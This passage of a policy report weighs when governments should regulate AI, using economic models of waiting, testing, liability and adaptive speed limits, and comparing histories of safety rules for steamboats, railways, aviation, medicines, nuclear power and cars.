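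It needs different mathematics, though, because the original equation assumes that equipment prices never change. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, about 30 times Du's figure for training GPT-4.5. The newer figure probably covers more than training, but the cost of staying at the frontier has plainly risen. Rising costs could drive firms out even if nothing they owned had become obsolete. The equation supports the general idea that a fast-moving industry may have its shakeout early, but no one should use it to choose a year for a new law.

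### The position in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the evidence does not show that a general shakeout of AI developers has begun. Entry slowed after 2023 and some developers have since left, so their number may be close to its peak. But Cebrian and colleagues' count ends in February 2025, before AI21 stopped selling models and before the newest developers raised money. China is the most likely exception, but the evidence there is also only descriptive, with no count of developers.

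The leading AI companies are all still in business and keep overtaking one another. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, OpenAI led until the autumn of 2025, then Google took the lead, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic was ahead. Many investors are betting that several developers will succeed. But a shakeout among smaller developers looks likely in the next few years, because few of them can afford to keep training models that customers will pay for.

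The most useful measure would be the number of organisations that train a new model from scratch each year. If it fell for two or three years while AI use kept growing, that would be good evidence of a shakeout. A count of all releases could miss a shakeout, because a company like 01.AI can keep releasing products after it stops pretraining. Earlier warnings would be a further fall in the number of first-time developers and more price rises like Zhipu's, which would suggest that the strongest sellers no longer feared being undercut. If AI use fell along with the number of developers, the cause would more likely be weak demand than the advantages of size.

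## The trade-off between acting early and waiting to learn

A government that waits for the AI industry to settle before writing safety rules might wait for years. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what people would learn in the meantime and how much they could still change afterwards.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He added that once the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

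Eguiluz and colleagues stress that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He had little faith in better forecasting, so he proposed keeping decisions correctable by preferring choices that people can easily reverse. For example, a hospital that buys an AI system to read scans can return to the old method within a day if it has kept its radiologists, but may need years to rebuild the department if it has dismissed them.

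### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, using it causes a one-time, irreversible loss of 70. Using it from the start is worth

10 + 10 − 0.2 × 70 = 6

Now suppose everyone waits one period. If time alone reveals the danger, for instance because researchers find it in a laboratory, people will use the technology in the second period only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which beats using it now.

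If people can learn about the danger only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting a period. They would then face the same risk with only one period of benefits left, for a net payoff of 10 − 14 = −4. They would therefore never use the technology, so the value of waiting is zero.

The benefits, the odds and the loss are the same in both cases, so the answers differ only because of how people learn. If waiting has only some chance of revealing the truth, waiting is better only if that chance is above 75%. When time alone reveals the danger, waiting is better for any loss above 60.

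A small trial can change the answer again. The table assumes that a trial on a tenth of users would reveal any danger and, except in the third row, would cause a tenth of the harm.

| How the danger comes to light | Use fully now | Wait one period | Try it on a tenth of users first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone reveals it | 6 | 8 | 7.8 |
| Only use reveals it | 6 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Only use reveals it, and even a small trial causes the whole loss | 6 | 0 | −3 |
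| Only use reveals it, and the harm is 35 a period until people stop | 11 | 3 | 8.3 |

In the second row, the trial earns 1 in the first period and causes an average loss of 1.4. It then lets everyone use a safe technology, which is worth 8 on average. The remaining 0.2 comes from trial users who have already suffered the loss and keep using the technology. The third row describes something like a laboratory virus, where a single escape could do all the damage. In the last row, people can end the harm by withdrawing the technology, and using it fully from the start is the best choice.

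"Waiting" in this example means not using the technology, but in debates about AI it usually means letting companies release products while the government holds off on rules, which corresponds to the "use fully now" column. The case for regulators waiting therefore depends on use revealing the danger in time, or on the danger being small.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then.

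Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. If μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which disaster would strike if it were, then μ falls at the rate

λ × μ × (1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with μ at 20% and sets λ at 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to 8.4%, and after 40 years it has fallen to 3.3%.

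In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the sectors where a new technology could do the least damage should switch to it first, and the most dangerous ones last. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as confidence grows. They assume that half of the sectors that had switched would be unable to switch back after a disaster, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the last sector should switch after about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the last sector should wait almost 60 years.

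A faster-improving technology should sometimes take longer to spread, partly because it would do more damage by the time a disaster struck. Its largest benefits also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little. This result applies to the later stages of adoption. With the same numbers, the equations give a first switch at about year 9 for the faster technology and year 18 for the slower one. The result also requires potential damage larger than the technology's output. Where the potential damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

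Private firms switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use, set separately for each sector, would correct this. If the government can't set separate taxes, it can improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

The weakest assumption is that people learn equally fast however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it as a simplification because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that early use might teach people more. Their figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on this assumption. If nobody used the technology or could study it otherwise, 40 years without signs of harm would provide no reassurance.

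### Testing and liability

A government could also require testing. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough by itself. When tests were cheap, requiring them and making developers liable for harm came close to the best outcome, even if developers could not pay for all the harm they caused.

The May 2026 version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) has a different main result because it assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. If the possible loss in the two-period example were 120 instead of 70, a 20% chance of danger would make the expected loss 24. That is more than the total benefit of 20, so society would not want full release. But a developer who put the chance at 2% would expect to pay only 2.4 in damages and would release the product anyway.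 Liability fails in this case even if the courts work perfectly and the developer can pay in full.

A tax charged in advance could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer really believed. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate their worry, because that would lower their tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the expected harm is low enough for full release. If it isn't, the developer may release the product only to a limited group, whose size balances the value of what the test would reveal against the harm it might do. The regulator then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. In the model, this rule achieves the best outcome, and the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs because the limit applies to every developer, however optimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues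 compare the rule to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, although Anthropic chose that restriction itself.

The proof uses the regulator's beliefs to judge what is best. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the same rule keeps a good product off the market. The test is also useful only if the regulator can still act on its results. In the special case where release is irreversible, the regulator has nothing left to decide after the test, so it must allow or forbid the product at the start.

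Some harms may not show up in a small group either. A few thousand testers can discover that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but not how an election changes when most voters use it. In the model, the chance of learning something can therefore depend on the number of testers, but nobody has measured how large a test of a frontier AI model would need to be.

### Learning through use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reverses Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning. He concludes that if regulators learn about harms from real-world use, faster AI adoption is generally better because harms are discovered sooner and people get the benefits earlier. The case for faster adoption is even stronger if adoption is reversible, as in the last row of the table above.

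Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Laboratory tests cannot show, for instance, how a school system will change when every pupil has a chatbot.

The disagreement also affects views on policy. Acemoglu signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to an article in Business & Finance. A pause makes sense if researchers can find the dangers during it, but it makes much less sense if only wider use would reveal them.

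Gans's conclusion depends on harms becoming visible soon after adoption, while people can still respond. Wider use does not guarantee this. A regulator may learn less from a thousand schools that adopt an AI tutor without measuring the results than from ten that run a proper trial. Some dangers can also be detected before release. Before any customer has access to a model, its developer can test whether it can break into a computer network. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for gradual social harms, and much weaker for a dangerous ability that a laboratory test could detect.

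### A speed limit that adapts

People learn about most technologies both by developing or deploying them further and by letting time pass. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines these two ways of learning in a single model. At each date, a firm chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology. It can raise the level or keep it the same, but never lower it. The technology is either good or bad, and higher levels increase society's gain from a good technology and its loss from a bad one.

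The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, because it captures more than its share of the gains or suffers less than its share of the harm. The regulator can choose from a wide range of taxes and bans that depend on what the firm has done so far.

One of the regulator's options is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets a maximum level, which it revises as new information arrives. The firm may choose any level up to the maximum without paying anything, but may not exceed it. To find the right maximum, the regulator asks what level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

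Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this speed limit:

- No other tax or limit in the model guarantees society a higher expected payoff in the worst case. This holds when the worst case covers every way the firm might learn, and also when it covers every preference of the kind described above as well.
- If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that is both time-consistent and optimal in the broader of these two worst cases. Time-consistent means that, whatever has happened so far, the regulator has no replacement rule that would do at least as well in every case and better in some.

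The first proof has two steps. The first step puts a ceiling on what any rule can guarantee. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can beat the path the regulator would choose for itself. The second step shows that the speed limit always reaches that ceiling. A firm that knows more may choose to go slower than the limit, but this can only help society. The firm likes risk more than society does, so anything that persuades it to slow down gives society an even stronger reason to want the slower pace.

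Time consistency matters because governments change. If firms expect a later government to abandon a rule, they may behave differently from the start to influence what replaces it.

The theorems determine the form of the rule but not how strict it is. In the two-period example, similar reasoning gives a first-period limit of zero if time alone reveals the danger. If a small trial reveals it and causes only a small part of the harm, the limit would allow just the trial. If only full use would reveal the danger, the limit would allow full use immediately. Both theorems are therefore consistent with a speed limit that never slows anyone down. They also provide a worst-case guarantee, which is different from the best average result, and a regulator confident about how firms learn might prefer a different rule.

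The model's weakest assumption is that there is only one firm. A developer that obeyed a speed limit could lose customers to a foreign rival that didn't, so the regulator would slow the company without slowing the technology. The regulator also has to measure the technology's "level". Training compute is a poor measure, because a compute limit can cover one design and miss another of similar ability, such as Kimi K2.5.

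### When the value of safety research is unknown

Waiting also helps if people use the time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a bad technology can become good over time. But a regulator who promises safety by a certain date has to know how quickly researchers can achieve it.

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who makes two promises at once. (Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, is not the Joshua Gans discussed above.) The first promise is a ceiling on the monthly risk of losing control of AI for good. The second is a deadline that limits how many months late each new level of capability may arrive, so that a rival doesn't overtake the leading developer. In the model, a developer divides its growing computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The danger at any moment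 is

(danger of running the current model + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger. Nobody knows how much a month of research adds to S, but the regulator must write the rule before finding out.

Gan first derives a condition that every possible rule must meet. By the end, the developer needs enough safety knowledge to bring its final model under the ceiling, and it can't produce that knowledge faster than it would with all its computing power devoted to safety. Productivity a, measured relative to a reference level, must therefore satisfy

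a ≥ ln(h/c) / (m × (T + L))

In this formula, h is the final model's danger with no safety knowledge, c is the ceiling, and m is the most knowledge a developer could gain in a month at the reference productivity. T is the number of months development takes at full speed, and L is the delay the deadline allows.

Gan's numerical scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. Without protection, the final model's danger is about 57 times the ceiling, and the natural logarithm of 57 is about 4.05. The developer can reduce this logarithm by at most 0.236 a month at the reference productivity, so it needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, 18 for full-speed development and 12 of permitted delay, so its productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the reference level. If the regulator can't rule out lower productivity,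 no rule can guarantee both promises.

Meeting this condition isn't enough, since a developer that spent all its computing power on safety would never finish the final model. Gan constructs a policy called learn-then-replay, in which the developer devotes everything to safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so the same capability research takes an eighth of the total by then instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. With this policy, the developer can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the reference level, which is 21% above the minimum. Whether it can keep both when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

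If the productivity of safety research is 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of the value over the first two. With better evidence about safety research, a regulator could keep both promises with a much smaller loss. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the reference level, the loss would be 4.1% over five years, although the risk would still be 8% if productivity were exactly at that level.

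The 75% figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk leaves the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged if the ceiling falls in proportion. A more serious weakness is the assumption that safety knowledge from early models protects later ones completely. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, learn-then-replay would need about 2.2 times the minimum productivity instead of 1.21 times.

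Slowing down can even raise the total risk. If safety research achieved nothing, a constant cap on the share of computing power used for capability research would make the world spend longer with each dangerous AI model. In one version of the scenario, this adds 5.4 percentage points to the risk. The apparent conflict with the case for speed limits comes from how the two models assume development ends. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, society can stop at a low level if the news is bad. In Gan's, development always reaches the final level and the danger ends there, so a slowdown without useful research only prolongs the exposure.

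### The case against acting early

Opponents of early rules can accept all of these models and still object to acting now. They can be fairly sure that delaying a technology loses some of its benefits, while the harm that the delay prevents may never occur. In the two-period example, there is an 80% chance that waiting gives up a benefit of 10 and prevents no harm. If the technology helps to discover medicines, the loss includes the deaths of people those medicines would have saved.

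An early rule may also aim at the wrong risk. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) warns that detailed requirements for a new technology can write early assumptions into law and limit experimentation. It adds that poorly designed rules can protect established firms or drive activity to places with weaker rules. A mistaken rule also takes up the time of officials who might otherwise notice the real problem.

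Collingridge's dilemma applies to laws as well as technologies. A rule becomes harder to change once companies have built compliance departments around it and officials have built careers on it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) says the European Union's AI Act will be difficult to amend, although the Act includes ways to update some key provisions. But some early rules are easy to undo. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI about 15 months after it was issued.

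People who raise these objections want evidence before governments regulate. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Eguiluz and colleagues quote, warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". Supporters of this approach often point to the 1990s, when American policy largely shielded the internet from regulation and online commerce flourished. Carvão and colleagues note that critics draw the opposite lesson from social media, which they say has damaged mental health and democracy after two decades of light regulation.

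Experience since 2023 gives some support to waiting to learn before acting. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour speed limits in principle, but they think the call for a pause now looks premature. In their judgment, more powerful systems have not caused significant harm, and building them has taught people a great deal.

That is a fair point about what happened, but it is weaker evidence about whether the decision was reasonable. In the two-period example, waiting is the right choice when time alone reveals the danger, yet it will look like a mistake four times out of five. A few years without a disaster may also provide little reassurance. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, three such years lower the estimated probability of danger only from 20% to about 18%. If a disaster would typically arrive within two years instead of twenty, the same three years would lower it to about 5%. People who disagree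 about how reassuring the record is may be disagreeing about how quickly the harm would appear.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence arrives while people can still act on it. Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken over time, even as information improves. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders is most useful before anyone knows how bad the disease is. An outbreak that doubles every four days grows from 100 cases to 25,600 in 32 days. By then, people know much more about the disease but may no longer be able to contain it.

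A pandemic is an imperfect comparison, because health officials know from earlier diseases roughly how infections spread. They also know that most new viruses never cause a pandemic, and closing borders for each one would be ruinous. The argument supports early action where harm could spread quickly and be hard to reverse, but it is much weaker where harm grows slowly and stops when people withdraw the product.

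Past trends may not give much warning either. Kolt and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Terence Tao had expected to resist AI for several years. OpenAI's o3 model solved more than 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models. An official who had waited to see steady improvement before preparing for this ability would have had no time left.

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) simulates two ways of improving on the timetable of the EU's AI Act. Starting the rules a year earlier reduces the "social burden" by 64%, while halving the two years it takes to apply them reduces it by 30%. But Kim measures this burden as the gap between the spread of AI and the coverage of the law, and assumes the rules themselves have no drawbacks. The simulation therefore provides no evidence against people who worry that early rules will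 be bad ones.

People who demand evidence before acting could address the risk of acting too late by saying in advance what evidence would change their minds and who would collect it, but they are rarely required to. Kolt and colleagues point out that even adaptive frameworks don't specify what information should trigger a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would need to learn before adding a new kind of AI system to its high-risk list. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules can't cover every situation in advance. But without an agreed trigger, a government can keep waiting even after the evidence is available.

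## When earlier industries got their safety rules

American governments have been deciding when to regulate new technologies since the 1830s, usually without an agreed trigger. The table lists nine sets of rules from six industries and shows which phase of its life cycle each industry was in when it got them. The phases are approximate, because full counts of producers exist for few of these industries and some, such as railways, sell a service rather than a product.

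| Industry and date | Phase | Trigger | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, 1838 | Design settling | Explosion that killed 151 people | Inspection with no set test, plus liability |
| Steamboat boilers, 1852 | Mature | Several deadly explosions in a few months | Yearly pressure tests, required equipment, licences for crew |
| Boilers on land, 1915 | Mature | Factory explosion that killed 58 people in 1905 | Engineers' voluntary code, later state law |
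| Railways, 1893 | Mature | Years of deaths and injuries among workers | Required brakes and couplers |
| Civil aviation, 1926 | Fluid | Request from the industry | Licences for pilots, certificates for aircraft |
| Medicines, 1938 | Early years of modern drugs | Poisoning that killed more than 100 people | Evidence of safety before sale |
| Medicines, 1962 | Established research industry | Birth defects, mostly abroad | Evidence of effectiveness and formal approval |
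| Nuclear power, 1954 | Before the first commercial plant | Decision to admit private companies | Licences to build and operate |
| Cars, 1966 | Mature, 57 years after the number of makers peaked | Accumulated deaths and a public campaign | Mostly performance standards |

### Two laws for steamboat boilers

Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that refilled the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped. The water level then fell, leaving hot metal exposed to the fire. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that crews knew low water was dangerous but didn't know why.

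A steamboat boiler explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830. The federal government responded by paying the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study why boilers exploded. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the idea that the water turned into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. A bill for federal inspections failed in 1832.

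In April 1838, the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people. The U.S. Senate had already passed a steamboat safety bill, and the House then passed it too, creating the first federal safety regulation. Under the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, inspectors judged whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use", and the boat's owner paid each of them $5. The law didn't say how to test a boiler. It made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

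In 1852, the U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger boats. Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the level allowed in use. The law allowed 110 pounds per square inch for a new boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron, and inspectors rated other boilers by their strength relative to this one. A 48-inch boiler of the same iron would have been limited to about 96 pounds, because the pressure a cylinder can hold falls in proportion to its width. The reference boiler had the same dimensions as the typical boiler in the design that had become dominant by the end of the 1830s, and having a settled design made the rule much easier to write.

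The government also took over paying the inspectors, who could license engineers and pilots. Owners on the western rivers wanted these changes, while those on the east coast tended to oppose the law.

The next table averages the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths from explosions per billion person-miles |
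|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

Explosions were already becoming rarer before 1838, which may be part of why both laws look successful in this table. After allowing for that trend, Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the first law and a clear effect of the second. The western rivers had 5 explosions in 1853, compared with about 22 if the earlier pattern had continued. The gap had narrowed by 1860, when there were 6 explosions and the expected number was 10.

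The 1852 law may not account for all of the improvement. In the years just before it, owners had widely adopted "doctor pumps", which kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was stopped, and better water gauges were also spreading. The law did then speed up the use of steam gauges.

The number of deaths that led to the second law is uncertain. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, counts more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the law passed. Langlois and colleagues' rates imply only about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852. Accidents elsewhere in the country might account for some of the difference.

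Safety rules for boilers on land came much later. In 1880 alone, 170 of them exploded and killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905, Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules, which it published in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then wrote a national code at the suggestion of a president who ran a boiler company. ASME published the code in 1915, and most states later made it law, according to the society's *Engineering History*.

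Some manufacturers fought the code. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, one of them, John C. Parker, attacked it as propaganda for state control of boiler design. ASME says the code contributed significantly to public safety, though the code is its own work.

### Railway brakes and couplers

Railway workers in the 1880s had to step between moving freight cars to join them and walk along the roofs to set the brakes by hand. In 1893, one in nine trainmen was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993). Unions campaigned for a federal law. Railway companies generally opposed regulation because of its cost, but conflicting state laws persuaded some to prefer a single national standard.

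By then the technology existed. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869, and Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* counts 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars with his automatic version by 1880. He adapted it for long freight trains in about 1887. Ely Janney had also developed a coupler that locked on contact. Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that railways began installing this equipment after 1888 because it raised both productivity and safety. The first federal accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, made the danger hard to dispute.

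In 1893, the U.S. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act (*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*), which gave railways until January 1898 to fit air brakes and automatic couplers. The act let the railways' own association set one technical detail, the standard height of the couplers, and allowed the Interstate Commerce Commission to extend the deadlines. The companies asked for more time and got it, so the act did not take full effect until August 1900.

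Coupling accidents killed 1.73 of every 1,000 trainmen in 1893 and 0.70 in 1908, and the injury rate fell from 49 per 1,000 to 11. But the timing weakens the case that the law caused these declines. The death rate had already dropped to 1.13 in 1894, four years before the law's original deadline and during a depression that reduced traffic, and it did not fall steadily after 1901. The injury figures give the law more support, since the rate fell from 28 to 11 between 1899 and 1901, as the last extensions ran out.

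The act also reduced only the dangers it covered. By Aldrich's figures, deaths from coupling and braking fell from 4.98 per 1,000 trainmen in 1889 to 2.81 in 1901. Deaths from all other causes rose from 3.54 to 4.54, which offset almost half of that decline.

### An aviation industry that wanted rules

In the early 1920s, anyone in the United States could fly almost any aircraft without a federal licence or inspection. This was bad for business because passengers, insurers and investors had little reason to trust a new airline. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), industry leaders urged Congress to act because they believed the airplane "could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action".

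Accidents contributed indirectly to aviation's safety rules. In September 1925, a navy airship, the *Shenandoah*, broke up in a storm and 14 men died. An army officer, Billy Mitchell, publicly accused military leaders of negligence, and President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study aviation. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, Coolidge sent the board's report to Congress with his full support and signed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. The crash helped put aviation on the political agenda, but the act met a commercial need unrelated to the airship.

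U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act* (1926) offered the aviation industry help as well as rules. It required the secretary of commerce to "foster air commerce", including by encouraging airports and studying how the industry could grow. The Department of Commerce also had to build navigation aids, license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, according to FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*. A company that submitted to inspection therefore gained lighted routes and a government certificate to show its customers.

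Aircraft were still in their fluid phase. Many were wood-and-fabric biplanes, and the DC-3, which became the dominant design, was ten years away. But officials could check whether a pilot was able to fly and a wing could carry a given load without knowing what the standard airliner would look like. The certificates applied to individual designs, so manufacturers could still develop the all-metal aircraft that replaced the biplanes.

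The rules changed as officials learned from accidents. In 1931, the wooden wing of a Fokker airliner broke up in flight, and all eight people on board died, including the football coach Knute Rockne. The government temporarily grounded aircraft of that type and required closer inspection of their wings, where internal damage was hard to see. This made metal aircraft more attractive to airlines.

Domestic airlines had roughly 28 passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles in 1930 and about 3 in 1940. Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from the Air Commerce Act of 1926, because engines, radios and weather forecasts improved during the same years and there is no reliable data from before 1926. The act did not stop the industry from growing. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and more than 170,000 in 1929.

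The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave the government control over entry, exit, routes and fares, according to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*. Earlier rules on pilot licences and wing checks had not required such control.

### Medicines in two steps

A 1906 law let the federal government act against mislabelled medicines, but companies could still sell a new drug without testing it. A bill to change this had been before Congress in various forms since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had checked the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Officials could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

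Congress passed the stalled reform in 1938. A company now had to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe, and could sell the drug if the agency did not object in time. Animal tests that would have exposed the poison were already routine, so regulators could ask for them at once.

This law proved its value more than twenty years later. Thalidomide, a sedative that many countries allowed pregnant women to take, caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety and kept the drug off the market. Some American women received it in company trials or obtained it abroad, but the country avoided most of the harm.

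Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was in trouble until the thalidomide story broke. The 1962 amendments required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval. Such a rule would have been very difficult to apply in 1938, because the modern randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, became established only after a British study of streptomycin in 1948.

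The agency then reviewed the drugs it had accepted under the old law. By 1984, it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had other causes, too, including a shortage of easy discoveries. The 1938 law is therefore easier to defend than the 1962 amendments, although the 1962 test was scientifically better.

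### Nuclear licences before there were plants

In the United States, nuclear power was subject to licensing before there was an industry. The federal government owned all reactors until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run them with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The government passed the law because it wanted companies to develop nuclear electricity, not in response to an accident. The first full-scale American plant devoted to generating electricity, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began producing power in December 1957.

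Nuclear regulators had almost no operating record to learn from, so they asked applicants to imagine the worst accident they thought credible and show that the plant's design and distance from towns would protect the public. A government study in 1957 estimated that an extreme accident could kill 3,400 people, but gave no confident estimate of how likely one was. Congress limited the companies' liability that year because insurers would not cover the whole risk. The first full study of accident probabilities at American plants did not appear until 1975.

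No accident at an American commercial nuclear plant has caused a known death from radiation, even though one reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. But the early licensing system had two serious weaknesses. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate the industry, until Congress abolished it in 1974 to separate those jobs. Regulators also kept changing technical requirements while plants were under construction, which added to delays and costs. Economists disagree about how much of the rise in costs came from regulation and how much from high interest rates, poor management and custom-built designs.

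### Cars, half a century after the peak

The number of American car makers peaked in 1909, by Klepper's count. *Regulating Automobiles* (Haight and Thieme, 2013) reports that half of American families owned a car by 1927. States licensed drivers and set traffic rules, but the federal government left car design almost entirely to manufacturers. By the early 1950s, more than a million Americans had died in traffic accidents.

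Congress began regulating car safety with minor parts. *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program* (Rothberg, 1976) describes a 1962 law on brake fluid and a 1963 law on seat belt quality that did not require anyone to install the belts. In 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed manufacturers for dangerous designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a televised Senate hearing in March 1966. The Senate later passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act by 76 to 0.

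By this time researchers understood crashes well enough that a lack of knowledge was no longer the main obstacle. They had measured what sudden stops do to the human body, used dummies in crash tests and studied injuries from real accidents. Volvo had introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959.

Rothberg explains that the House committee wanted rules about results. A regulator could set a standard for how well a car's brakes worked, for example, but could not tell the manufacturer how to design them. The early standards covered brakes, tyres, lights and protection for people inside the car, and mostly required only what engineers could already do.

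A more ambitious rule was much harder to put into effect. Around 1970, only 25% to 30% of motorists wore seat belts, so officials decided to require protection that worked without the driver doing anything. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, describe the test, in which a dummy had to avoid specified injuries when a car hit a barrier at up to 30 miles an hour. The government expected manufacturers to pass it with airbags and set a deadline of July 1973 for front seats, but then repeatedly changed or delayed the rule. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s, after Congress passed another law.

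Car makers also resisted limits on exhaust fumes in the 1970s, but those limits took effect sooner. Lee and colleagues cite David Gerard and Lester Lave's explanation that manufacturers had more to gain by fighting the safety rule, because the safety regulator could postpone its own deadlines. The environmental regulator needed an act of Congress to postpone its main ones. Lee and colleagues think the complexity of the technology mattered too. Both rules applied to the same few companies in the same phase of the industry's life cycle, so the phase cannot explain the difference in timing.

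Opposition from drivers could also end a safety rule. Under a federal rule, many 1974 cars would not start unless the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The device annoyed so many people that Congress banned the requirement the same year.

### Did drivers cancel the benefit?

National Safety Council figures used by Langlois and colleagues show 182 road deaths per billion vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s, 60 in 1957, 55 in 1967, 34 in 1977 and 26 in 1987. The rate fell by only 8% in the decade before the first federal standards took effect and by 39% in the next. But a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour was also introduced in 1974, and roads and medical care were improving.

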